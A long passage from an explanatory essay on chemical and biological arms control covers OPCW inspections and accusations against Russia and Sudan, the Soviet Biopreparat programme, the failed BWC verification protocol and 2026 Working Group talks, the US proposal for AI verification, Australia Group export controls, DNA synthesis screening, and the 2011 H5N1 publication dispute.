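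Soviet chemists developed Novichok agents late in the Cold War, but the treaty's schedules did not include them. The general purpose criterion still made them illegal as weapons. Because they were unlisted, however, a laboratory making small amounts had no automatic duty to report it, and routine inspectors had no listed substance to look for. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. The change came into force in June 2020.

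Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the schedules. Chemists can alter a molecule faster than 193 states can agree to amend the schedules. The delay in updating them mainly weakens declarations and routine inspections.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. In October 2026, the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* repeated Britain's view that it is highly likely Russia poisoned him with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Russia rejects the accusation. Epibatidine is not on the convention's schedules either. For years, most investigations had concerned nerve agents and chlorine. In 2026, the Executive Council agreed to improve the OPCW's ability to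 identify toxins of biological origin.

Chlorine presents a different problem because it is already well known. Waterworks and factories use it in large quantities, so no regime could withhold it from a country without endangering public health. Adding it to a schedule would produce a mass of declarations from its users, nearly all of them innocent. The intent to use a cylinder of chlorine as a weapon usually becomes clear only when someone does so, for example by dropping it from a helicopter, and by then inspectors can only help establish what happened.

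### Accusations against Russia and Sudan

Britain told the November 2026 conference that Russia was the gravest threat to the convention. It accuses Russia of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, and other toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. The United States had gone further in 2024, accusing Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent on Schedule 3. *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* reports the Ukrainian government's claim that chemical attacks have affected almost 3,000 of its soldiers. Russia denies using chemical weapons in Ukraine and has accused Ukrainian forces of using them.

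The OPCW has confirmed part of the account. At Ukraine's request, it tested samples from the combat zone in the Dnipropetrovsk region and found a toxic substance, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. Such a test identifies the chemical but not the army that used it. Ukraine published its own investigation shortly before the conference. Britain says OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met OPCW standards, and it wants the OPCW to identify those responsible.

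Russia has meanwhile lost influence in the organisation. In 2023 it received 65 votes, one short of keeping its Executive Council seat, and it has lost every election since. In November 2026 it received 46 votes, while Poland received 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that the voting method was unfair and that a single military and political bloc now held more than a third of the seats. His remarks, as reported in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026), do not address the accusations about Ukraine.

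In Sudan, the accused party is the army, which has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. The United States announced in May 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and imposed sanctions. In July 2026 it called for a full declaration and immediate, unrestricted inspections, and rejected Sudan's plan to investigate itself through a national committee, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). Sudan denies the allegations. A challenge inspection was the obvious way to get this access, but Washington apparently did not request one.

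The public evidence is serious but incomplete. A team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi about incidents in 2024 and 2025. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that two witnesses described a military aircraft, barrel-like objects and strange smells at the Al-Jaili oil refinery north of Khartoum, after which about 20 workers had trouble breathing. The team found the accounts of exposure credible, but allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that gaps in the evidence kept the team from concluding that anyone had used a chemical weapon.

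Sabrina Dallafior, who became the OPCW's director-general in July 2026, told the conference that she had offered Sudan technical help with its own investigation. She was disappointed that nobody had yet given her staff detailed information, and she urged states to share what they had, in confidence if necessary. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) also reports that the African group left Sudan off its new list for the Executive Council. The OPCW has its own laboratories, but it was still waiting for evidence from governments and newspapers because it had no access to the sites.

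### What inspection added to the ban

Inspectors were most useful where a state had decided to comply and wanted others to believe it, as with the American and Russian stockpiles and Syria since 2025. Routine industry inspections are harder to judge because nobody has publicly reported one that exposed a weapons programme. They may deter companies and governments from misusing declared plants, or cheats may work elsewhere, as Syria did.

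Inspection also changed what happened after a violation. When Syria used sarin, the parties could act on findings from a body they had created together instead of choosing between American and Russian intelligence. In 2018 independent laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury poison, although they did not say where it had been made. Findings like these did not force Assad to disclose his weapons, and the parties did not suspend his government's rights until eight years after it joined. But inspectors had kept open the questions about Syria's declaration, so the new Syrian government inherited a list of specific gaps to fill.

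Even the flawed disarmament of Syria probably saved lives. When Assad still had his full stockpile, the attack on Ghouta killed about 1,400 people. After he surrendered 1,300 tonnes of it, most attacks used chlorine, and the two best-known killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun and about 43 at Douma. The comparison is rough, since deaths also depend on the target, the weather and the amount of agent used, and fear of American air strikes may also have restrained Assad. Still, he had much less sarin to use, and outsiders knew how much he had given up because inspectors had measured it.

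## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The United States gave up the weapons banned by the Biological Weapons Convention before the treaty opened for signature in 1972. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited future work to defence. He extended the policy to toxins in February 1970.

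Nixon's advisers thought he was giving up very little. Biological agents take days to work, wind and sunlight make their effects unpredictable, and a contagious agent could infect the side that used it. The United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation. As a nuclear power, it also had good reason to avoid further research that might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

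The same low opinion of the weapons made verification seem less important. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, because a joint ban with chemical weapons looked out of reach. Its 1969 draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning both kinds of weapon together. It accepted a separate treaty in March 1971, but its own draft omitted the Secretary-General's investigations, as does the final text. Complaints go instead to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

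Soviet governments had long treated foreign inspection of their territory as legalized spying. American negotiators accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. The United States had also ended its own biological weapons program, and the Americans thought a country that cheated would gain only a weapon of doubtful value. Soviet leaders valued the weapons more highly, and some apparently never believed that the Americans had stopped.

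### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries (the governments that keep its official text), enlarged its biological weapons programme soon after signing. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise while its institutes developed weapons. The Defence Ministry kept its own laboratories, and the Agriculture Ministry worked on diseases of crops and livestock. Estimates of the programme's peak staff run as high as about 60,000, but nobody has a reliable count, and some of these people did ordinary research.

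Ken Alibek, who ran a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, later said the plant could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime production season. In peacetime it needed only seed cultures and trained staff, so a limit on stocks would hardly have affected it.

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. In 1980 the US government asked Moscow for an explanation, but it never took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation. American scientists, who had no access to the city, argued about the evidence for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, thought for some years that the Soviet account was plausible.

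Meselson changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992. The team found that most of the victims had spent the daytime in a narrow band stretching from the military laboratory in the direction the wind blew on 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line. Meselson and his colleagues estimated in *Science* in 1994 that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores, perhaps only a few milligrams. No accounting system would have detected such a small loss. Outsiders needed 13 years to get into the city and confirm the cause, whereas laboratories working for the OPCW identified the Salisbury nerve agent within six weeks of the attack in 2018.

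Western governments learned far more from defectors than from the outbreak. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the agency's real work. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 he let a joint team visit four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms and gave poor explanations for others. The visitors reported that one institute had a chamber for testing explosive aerosols, and that at another a junior employee let slip that staff were working with smallpox, which the site had no authority to hold. Alibek, who had risen to deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account.

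Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that year that the programme existed. In April he banned further offensive work, and in May he told a newspaper that military activity had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the region's Communist Party chief. In September Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. Western teams saw more civilian sites, but the Russian army never opened its main biological laboratories to them, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s. The US State Department has said since 2021 that it believes Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

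The 1991 visitors knew which buildings to ask to see and which answers to doubt because Pasechnik had told them. Inspectors without that help might have seen only a large vaccine industry. The visits still mattered, because the Soviet government could deny a defector's claims more easily than what foreign officials had seen for themselves.

### Yearly reports

In 1986, while the Soviet programme was near its height, the parties first tried to repair the treaty by agreeing to exchange information every year. They report on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and relevant research, and since 1991 on biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and past weapons work. Diplomats call these reports confidence-building measures. They resemble the declarations made under the chemical treaty, except that no inspector checks them.

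According to *BWC confidence-building measures*, parties still disagree about whether filing the reports is mandatory or merely encouraged. 2021 was the first year in which more than half of them filed, and the treaty has no formal capacity to compile or summarise the reports. A United Nations transcript from August 2025 records that parties last revised the forms in 2011, and then only slightly. Biologists published the CRISPR method of gene editing a year after that revision.

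Returns have since improved. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites a 2025 count by the treaty's support unit, in which 113 parties, about 60 per cent of the membership, had filed reports. Of those, 74 had restricted access, so the public could read reports from only 39 parties, about a fifth of all members.

States also face few consequences for filing a false report. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from 1987 and did not mention its weapons programme. Written claims can become useful later if someone obtains records to compare them with, as UN inspectors did in Iraq, but the convention does not assign anyone to do this.

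### Twenty-one ways to check

The 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons, and negotiators in Geneva were close to agreeing on a chemical weapons treaty with inspectors. That year the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint only.

VEREX assessed 21 measures. Some, such as reading scientific publications, tracking exports and watching sites by satellite, can be done from a distance. Others, such as interviewing staff, identifying key equipment, auditing records and taking samples, require access. The experts did not think any single measure could reliably distinguish permitted from forbidden work. For example, a sample may confirm that a laboratory has anthrax, but if the laboratory has declared a vaccine project, inspectors also need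 to check its records and interview its staff to judge whether the strain and amounts make sense for a vaccine.

VEREX reported in September 1993 that combinations of the measures would strengthen the convention, but warned that some of the technology was still immature or hard to buy (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*).

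In 1991, Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky argued for adding declarations and inspections to the convention. The huge American plant they described is good evidence that a military-scale programme leaves something for inspectors to find. Biopreparat weakens that argument a little, because the Soviet Union had hidden plants of comparable size inside what looked like a drug industry. Inspectors could easily have found the buildings but, as in Iraq, would have struggled to prove what they were for.

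### The protocol that failed

In 1994 the parties decided to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Over 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001, the Ad Hoc Group worked on definitions, better yearly reports, measures to promote compliance, and international cooperation in biology. The group also argued over quantity limits. Its last working text still had square brackets around disputed words. Revill and colleagues counted 1,222 opening brackets and 1,221 closing ones.

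The chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, tried to break the deadlock in 2001 with his own compromise text. It would have created an organisation in The Hague to run a weaker version of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification system.

| | Draft biological protocol, 2001 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | Biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, some work with listed agents | Weapons, past weapons plants, civilian plants that handle set quantities of chemicals |
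| **Regular visits** | Short visits to declared sites chosen at random, with about two weeks' notice | Routine inspections, with 48 hours' to five days' notice at industrial plants |
| **Suspected weapons site** | An investigation, if a majority of the executive council votes for it | A challenge inspection, unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it |

If a declaration looked wrong, other parties could also have asked the declaring state questions and then proposed a visit, which it could have declined. The random visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations, not to search for weapons.

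The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001 because its officials did not think it would help them catch cheats or deter a country that wanted biological weapons. They also worried that visitors would learn about American biodefence work, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of trade secrets.

The two complaints, that the visits are too weak and that they are too intrusive, can both be true. In Coe and Vaynman's model, no deal is possible when deterring cheating would require a state to reveal more than it safely can. A compromise drafted in that situation will be too weak to deter cheating and will still reveal more than is safe.

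Supporters of the draft replied that the Americans were comparing it with a perfect system, when the alternative was no system. A visit could not prove that a site was free of weapons work, but a government that used declared sites as cover would have to tell trained visitors a consistent false story year after year. If it moved the work elsewhere, it would lose that cover. Companies could protect their secrets by controlling what visitors saw, as chemical companies already did. Some supporters added that American negotiators had helped to weaken the measures that the United States was now criticizing as inadequate.

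The Soviet case partly supports the protocol's supporters. Many Biopreparat institutes were high-security laboratories or production plants that states would have had to declare, so foreign visitors might have reached them without a defector revealing them first. The visitors would have been much less likely to understand what they saw on a short visit with two weeks' notice. On balance, the protocol would probably have made cheating harder and helped other states ask better questions, but settled few of them.

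Other countries also hindered the talks. Revill and colleagues write that other major powers shared American concerns to some extent, and that most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification" for what they were negotiating. In May 2001 China, Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and three other countries asked the group to return to the older text with all its brackets. But the American rejection caused the talks to collapse. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended the conference for a year.

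Industry also behaved differently than it had over chemical weapons. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector in Iraq, who thought chemical companies had accepted inspection partly out of "historical guilt" over their part in making the weapons. Drug companies had no such history, and they faced no trade restrictions that they could escape by supporting the treaty.

### What a biological inspectorate would need

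The convention's budget for 2023 was $2.1 million, according to Revill. It paid for the parties' meetings and a support unit of four people, who organise those meetings, collect the yearly reports and encourage more countries to join. None of it paid for verification. In 2022 the OPCW spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections, about 15 times the convention's entire 2023 budget, and the IAEA allocated more than $166 million to nuclear verification, about 79 times that budget.

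Even with more money, inspectors would have too many sites to visit. Revill reports that about 17,000 institutions published papers on biology in 2022. At the OPCW's pre-pandemic rate of 241 inspections a year, visiting each one once would take about 70 years. A sensible regime would visit only a small share, as the draft protocol would have done, but somebody would have to choose which. Revill suggests that parties might agree on a list of agents to guide the choice, though the list would take a long time to negotiate and would miss anything new. It would also need to go beyond human disease. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty must also cover threats to agriculture and equipment.

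Revill wants a group of interested countries to hold trial inspections, as governments did while negotiating the chemical treaty. He and his co-authors also want the parties to repeat the VEREX exercise with newer tools, such as microbial forensics, which uses a microbe's genes and other traces to work out where it came from.

The parties also have no agreed way to handle accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine, which both countries denied. Russia called a consultative meeting of the parties, which settled nothing, and then became the first party to ask the Security Council to investigate under Article VI of the convention. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A treaty body with inspectors could have examined the laboratories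 and published what it found. Revill and colleagues recommend that the parties at least write down how such complaints should proceed.

### The Working Group

The parties did not discuss verification within the treaty for two decades after 2001. They put it back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up the current Working Group. The group covers seven topics: international cooperation, developments in science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries that suffer an attack, and the treaty's own organisation and finances. Delegations treat these as a package. For example, two new bodies, one to give scientific advice and one to promote cooperation, are meant to start together, and the drafters have put the paragraphs about them in matching order.

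Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks for CBW Events, has described how slowly they move. In the draft report, green marks text that delegations have agreed in formal session, and yellow marks text agreed only informally. When the August 2026 session opened, the chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, hoped to turn the yellow paragraphs green. Delegates objected to the first one and then to several more, although they had already accepted the wording informally. Meyer closed the day early and told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

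The talks made progress during the week, and by late August the treaty's support unit calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. That percentage overstates how close the parties were, because agreement on a paragraph is provisional. Under the consensus rule, one delegation can block the whole report, and if the report fails, nobody has to honour the parts they accepted. The remaining text also contained some of the hardest questions.

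Delegations disagreed about whether any future verification arrangements might be legally binding, a point on which the United States had raised questions. They also disagreed about whether the new bodies should themselves work by consensus, and about how far states may restrict transfers of biological materials and technology. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes the question of transfers as deeply contested. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the draft in recent sessions, while most others broadly supported it.

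American positions have shifted too. In 2022 the United States wanted the parties to endorse the Tianjin guidelines, which Chinese and American institutions helped write as principles for scientists' codes of conduct. In December 2025, Guthrie reports, it would endorse them only if the text also mentioned other guidelines, and by August 2026 it wanted to delete the reference.

Even full agreement on the draft would not give the convention inspectors. The draft would create another group, open to all parties, to develop compliance and verification measures. Meyer has warned that the 2027 review conference must be able to put decisions into effect immediately, or they could be delayed until the next conference in 2032.

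The Working Group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of the parties for 14 to 16 December. In late November the outcome was still open. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. He thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be the obvious choice, because its remit would cover investigations of alleged use.

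Guthrie also gives the convention much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s. It surely deserves some, but the American judgement in 1969 that the weapons were unreliable may also be part of the explanation, since armies have less reason to want a weapon they can't depend on. The two explanations are hard to separate, and the second would become weaker if new technology made the weapons more reliable.

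### The American proposal to use AI

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats because the United States had rejected the protocol. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) doubted that AI could solve the verification problem but thought the political signal was valuable, especially since Russia had called the idea "brilliant". He urged other parties to respond before American interest faded.

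AI could plausibly help with reading the yearly reports. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that a system could compare them across languages and years, find omissions, and check them against budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. It might flag a laboratory that suddenly buys equipment for handling dangerous pathogens, or stops publishing in a field where it used to be active. Human analysts would then decide whether to ask the government concerned about it.

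The 1994 review of Iraq's growth media was roughly this kind of work, and software might have done parts of it faster. But the review relied on information other governments had shared, and a system limited to public sources would have had much less. It would have had even less about the Soviet Union, where the state controlled what scientists published and filed false reports.

This also makes the method unfair to open countries. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that the system would flag states that publish a lot and overlook those that publish little. Two-thirds of the yearly reports are restricted, so a system trained on the public ones would miss most of what governments had declared. A hostile government could also plant misleading data.

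False alarms would also add work. If a system screened the 17,000 institutions that publish on biology and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of them, the false-alarm rate in the earlier inspection example, it would produce 340 false leads. AI can generate leads easily, but people still have to resolve them, and the convention's support unit had four staff. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, accepts that AI could find anomalies and help to analyse open sources, but says it cannot replace declarations, consultation and, where necessary, site visits.

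The American government has done little to develop the idea in public. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on it, and no plan followed. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the Working Group's December 2025 session. Instead it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, for which the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion.

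Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said that AI could help countries fill in their yearly reports, spot worrying research, detect outbreaks and screen orders for DNA. In the last paragraph of his speech, he called for new thinking on verification but did not mention AI there. The annual meeting of the parties had opened that morning and was over by the evening because Russia had blocked its agenda.

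Guthrie's daily reports from August 2026 mention AI as a source of new risks but describe no American plan for verification. The voluntary one-year pilot that Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes would still be possible. It would use only public data and the yearly reports, and each government could respond before anyone drew conclusions. The Review suggests that the proposed new group on compliance and verification could host the pilot. The parties will decide in December whether to create that group.

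## Restricting supplies, genetic sequences and research

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so governments that worry about biological weapons have relied heavily on controlling what people can buy. They require sellers of the supplies a weapons programme needs to check who is ordering them. Refusing an order can stop a programme before it has produced anything for an inspector to find.

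Controls work best on an input that has no easy substitute, comes from few suppliers and is hard to buy unnoticed. Enriched uranium meets all three conditions. It also helps if honest buyers are few or easy to recognise. Chlorine has many honest buyers, such as waterworks, so sellers would learn very little by questioning them all.

Buyers can get round a restriction by using a different input, finding a supplier in a country without controls, or making the input themselves. Zanders (2004), in *A Verification and Transparency Concept for Technology Transfers under the BTWC*, points out that supply controls make a weapons programme more expensive but don't change the demand for the weapon. The added expense is limited to the difference between the original price and the cost of the cheapest alternative. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ingredient costs $1 million on the open market,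 $3 million from a smuggler and $10 million to make at home. An export ban adds $2 million to the cost of the programme. If the smugglers are also stopped, the added cost rises to $9 million, but tightening export controls further adds nothing because the buyer can make the ingredient at home.

Iraq's chemical weapons programme bought precursors from Western companies in the early 1980s. As governments tightened their controls, it turned to middlemen and built plants to make its own precursors. Zanders argues, citing Iran, Iraq and South Africa, that controls aimed at one country can strengthen its leaders' commitment to acquiring the weapons, because the leaders can present the restrictions as a threat to the nation. All three governments also faced war or international isolation, so it is hard to tell how much the controls contributed.

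### The Australia Group

A UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that some of the materials had come from Western states. In response, 15 countries formed the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their export controls. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes how the group extended its controls to biological weapons in 1991 and grew to 42 states and the European Union. Australia always chairs the group, which has no treaty, and its members decide by consensus what to control. Russia and China are not members.

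The group publishes five lists, which cover precursors for chemical weapons, equipment for making chemicals, equipment for biology, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The first list has more than 60 chemicals, about 25 of which are not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

A company that wants to export a listed item, such as a large fermenter, must apply to its own government for a licence. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) tell officials to consider whether the stated use makes sense, whether the buyer has diverted goods before, who the middlemen are, and how well the receiving country controls its own exports. Officials must refuse if they judge that the item is meant for a weapon or that the risk of diversion is significant. Most members refuse very few applications.

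A buyer who is refused in one country might try another. Under the group's "no undercut" policy, a member that receives an essentially identical application must consult the member that refused the first one, but can still approve the sale afterwards. Members also have a catch-all rule for unlisted goods. Exporters need permission if their government warns them that an item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons, and they must notify the government if they know this themselves. The no-undercut policy does not apply to catch-all refusals, although members are encouraged to share information about them.

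The lists tend to grow. In 2024 the United States added machines that automatically make peptides (short chains of amino acids), according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*. Zanders thinks this growth has no natural end. A programme that can't buy a finished item can buy the things needed to make it, which have more uses and more suppliers, and regulators then have to decide whether to control those as well. The catch-all rule was meant to solve this problem, but exporters rarely know what a customer intends and have little chance of finding out after delivery.

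New suppliers are a further problem, because only Mexico and India have joined the group since 2007. Three other countries have formally promised to follow its rules, including Albania and Montenegro in 2025 (Australia Group 2026). But many countries outside the group use its lists. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to have export controls, and Brockmann reports that most countries that have introduced them since the resolution used some version of the group's lists.

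Export controls also do little about purchases inside a country. Aum Shinrikyo bought many of the chemicals for its sarin through front companies in Japan, which was a member of the Australia Group.

### The right to refuse and the right to trade

Many developing countries see the group as a club of rich states that decides who may have modern biology. They base their legal argument on Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which gives parties the right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Exporting states point to Article III, which forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons.

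Article X caused little dispute at first. *BWC Article X* (2025) traces it to a Soviet-bloc draft of 1971 that borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join. By the protocol talks of the 1990s, it had become one of the most bitterly contested subjects. Some delegations wanted to remove all restrictions on trade between parties, arguing that a verified treaty would make them unnecessary. Others wanted an international body to rule on refused licences, but exporting states would not give up the final decision.

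Cuba, Iran and Venezuela have led the complaints in recent years. They object to American sanctions as well as export licences, and say both keep medical supplies from their people. The accused governments reply that they do not block legitimate trade and already provide considerable help. Both sides' claims are hard to check. A government that refuses a licence because of secret intelligence will not publish its reasons, and a buyer cannot prove that it will never misuse a fermenter. By 2024 only 12 countries and the European Union had filed reports on the cooperation they provide.

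Inspectors might reduce this mistrust, but experience with chemical weapons gives little reason to think they would end it. Governments originally regarded the Australia Group as a temporary measure. In 1992 its members promised only to review their controls, and they kept them after the Chemical Weapons Convention created an inspectorate.

China has taken the dispute to the UN General Assembly, which passed its resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. No member of the Australia Group voted for any of them. Kazakhstan, which has followed the group's rules voluntarily since 2015, voted for all three, so a government can evidently adopt the controls and still object to how a few states use them.

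Under one model, the cooperation body being negotiated in Geneva would have a 20-member steering group and a voluntary fund for training and equipment. Most proposals would give the body no power to judge refusals. CBW Events reported that in August 2026 delegations agreed on the main wording of a paragraph about transfer restrictions by repeating what earlier conferences had accepted, but could agree on only one of its two sub-paragraphs.

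### Screening orders for DNA

Synthetic DNA looks like a better control point than a fermenter, because the order itself shows what the customer wants. A laboratory sends a company a sequence of genetic letters, called nucleotides, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. In 2002, scientists showed that they could build poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups responded by developing screening software that companies could choose to use.

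The company runs the order through software that looks for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist checks whether it points to a real danger, since dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. The company then checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the sequence. It ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises American government guidance, which also recommends checking anyone who later receives such DNA from the customer and recording each transfer.

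Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks that their competitors can skip. The checks can also fail. In a 2023 test, researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA.

The United States has tried to use its research budget to make screening the norm. A framework issued in April 2024 required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it (noted in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

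NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that under the new rules, suppliers to federally funded scientists must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

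The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Such in-house production weakens any supply control because the machines' owners no longer need to order DNA from a company. Under the new rules, the machines must run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This could work well for new machines if manufacturers make the restriction hard to remove.

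The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money, and a later president could change it. Congress could address both problems with a law. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, outlined in National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), would make all gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers. The House also has a bill. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies, signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies also have a commercial interest in such a law, because it would bind the competitors that undercut them.

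Rules elsewhere are less settled. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States.

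Screening might be useful even if some companies never adopt it. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that outsiders should not be able to tell which suppliers are lax. If a fifth of companies did not screen, a buyer who knew their names would order from them, but one who picked companies at random would try, on average, about four that screen before finding one that doesn't. Each of the four could report the order, so incomplete coverage deters people much better when reporting is compulsory.

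Screening tools mostly look for similarity to known sequences, but AI programs can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar and the protein may still work. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft and partner organisations found that existing tools missed some of these redesigned proteins, and some tools missed far more than others. After developers patched the software, it caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions that the researchers thought most likely to work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so that figure depends on computer predictions of which would work. They told screening companies and governments about the problem before publishing, and scientists who want the sensitive details must apply to an outside body that checks their reasons.

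Even perfect screening would not stop someone from collecting a pathogen from soil or a sick animal. Screening matters most for agents that are very hard to get any other way, such as smallpox.

### Holding back a paper

That kind of controlled access did not exist in 2011, when two teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from person to person. The teams wanted to find out whether it could become able to do so easily, and they submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

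In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work. The next month flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. The board's recommendation required a system for giving the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them, but none existed. Export controls made sharing the details harder, because they exempt published research but can apply to details withheld from publication.

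A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his final manuscript to *Science*. He got one under protest, then challenged the requirement in court. The court upheld it in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence.

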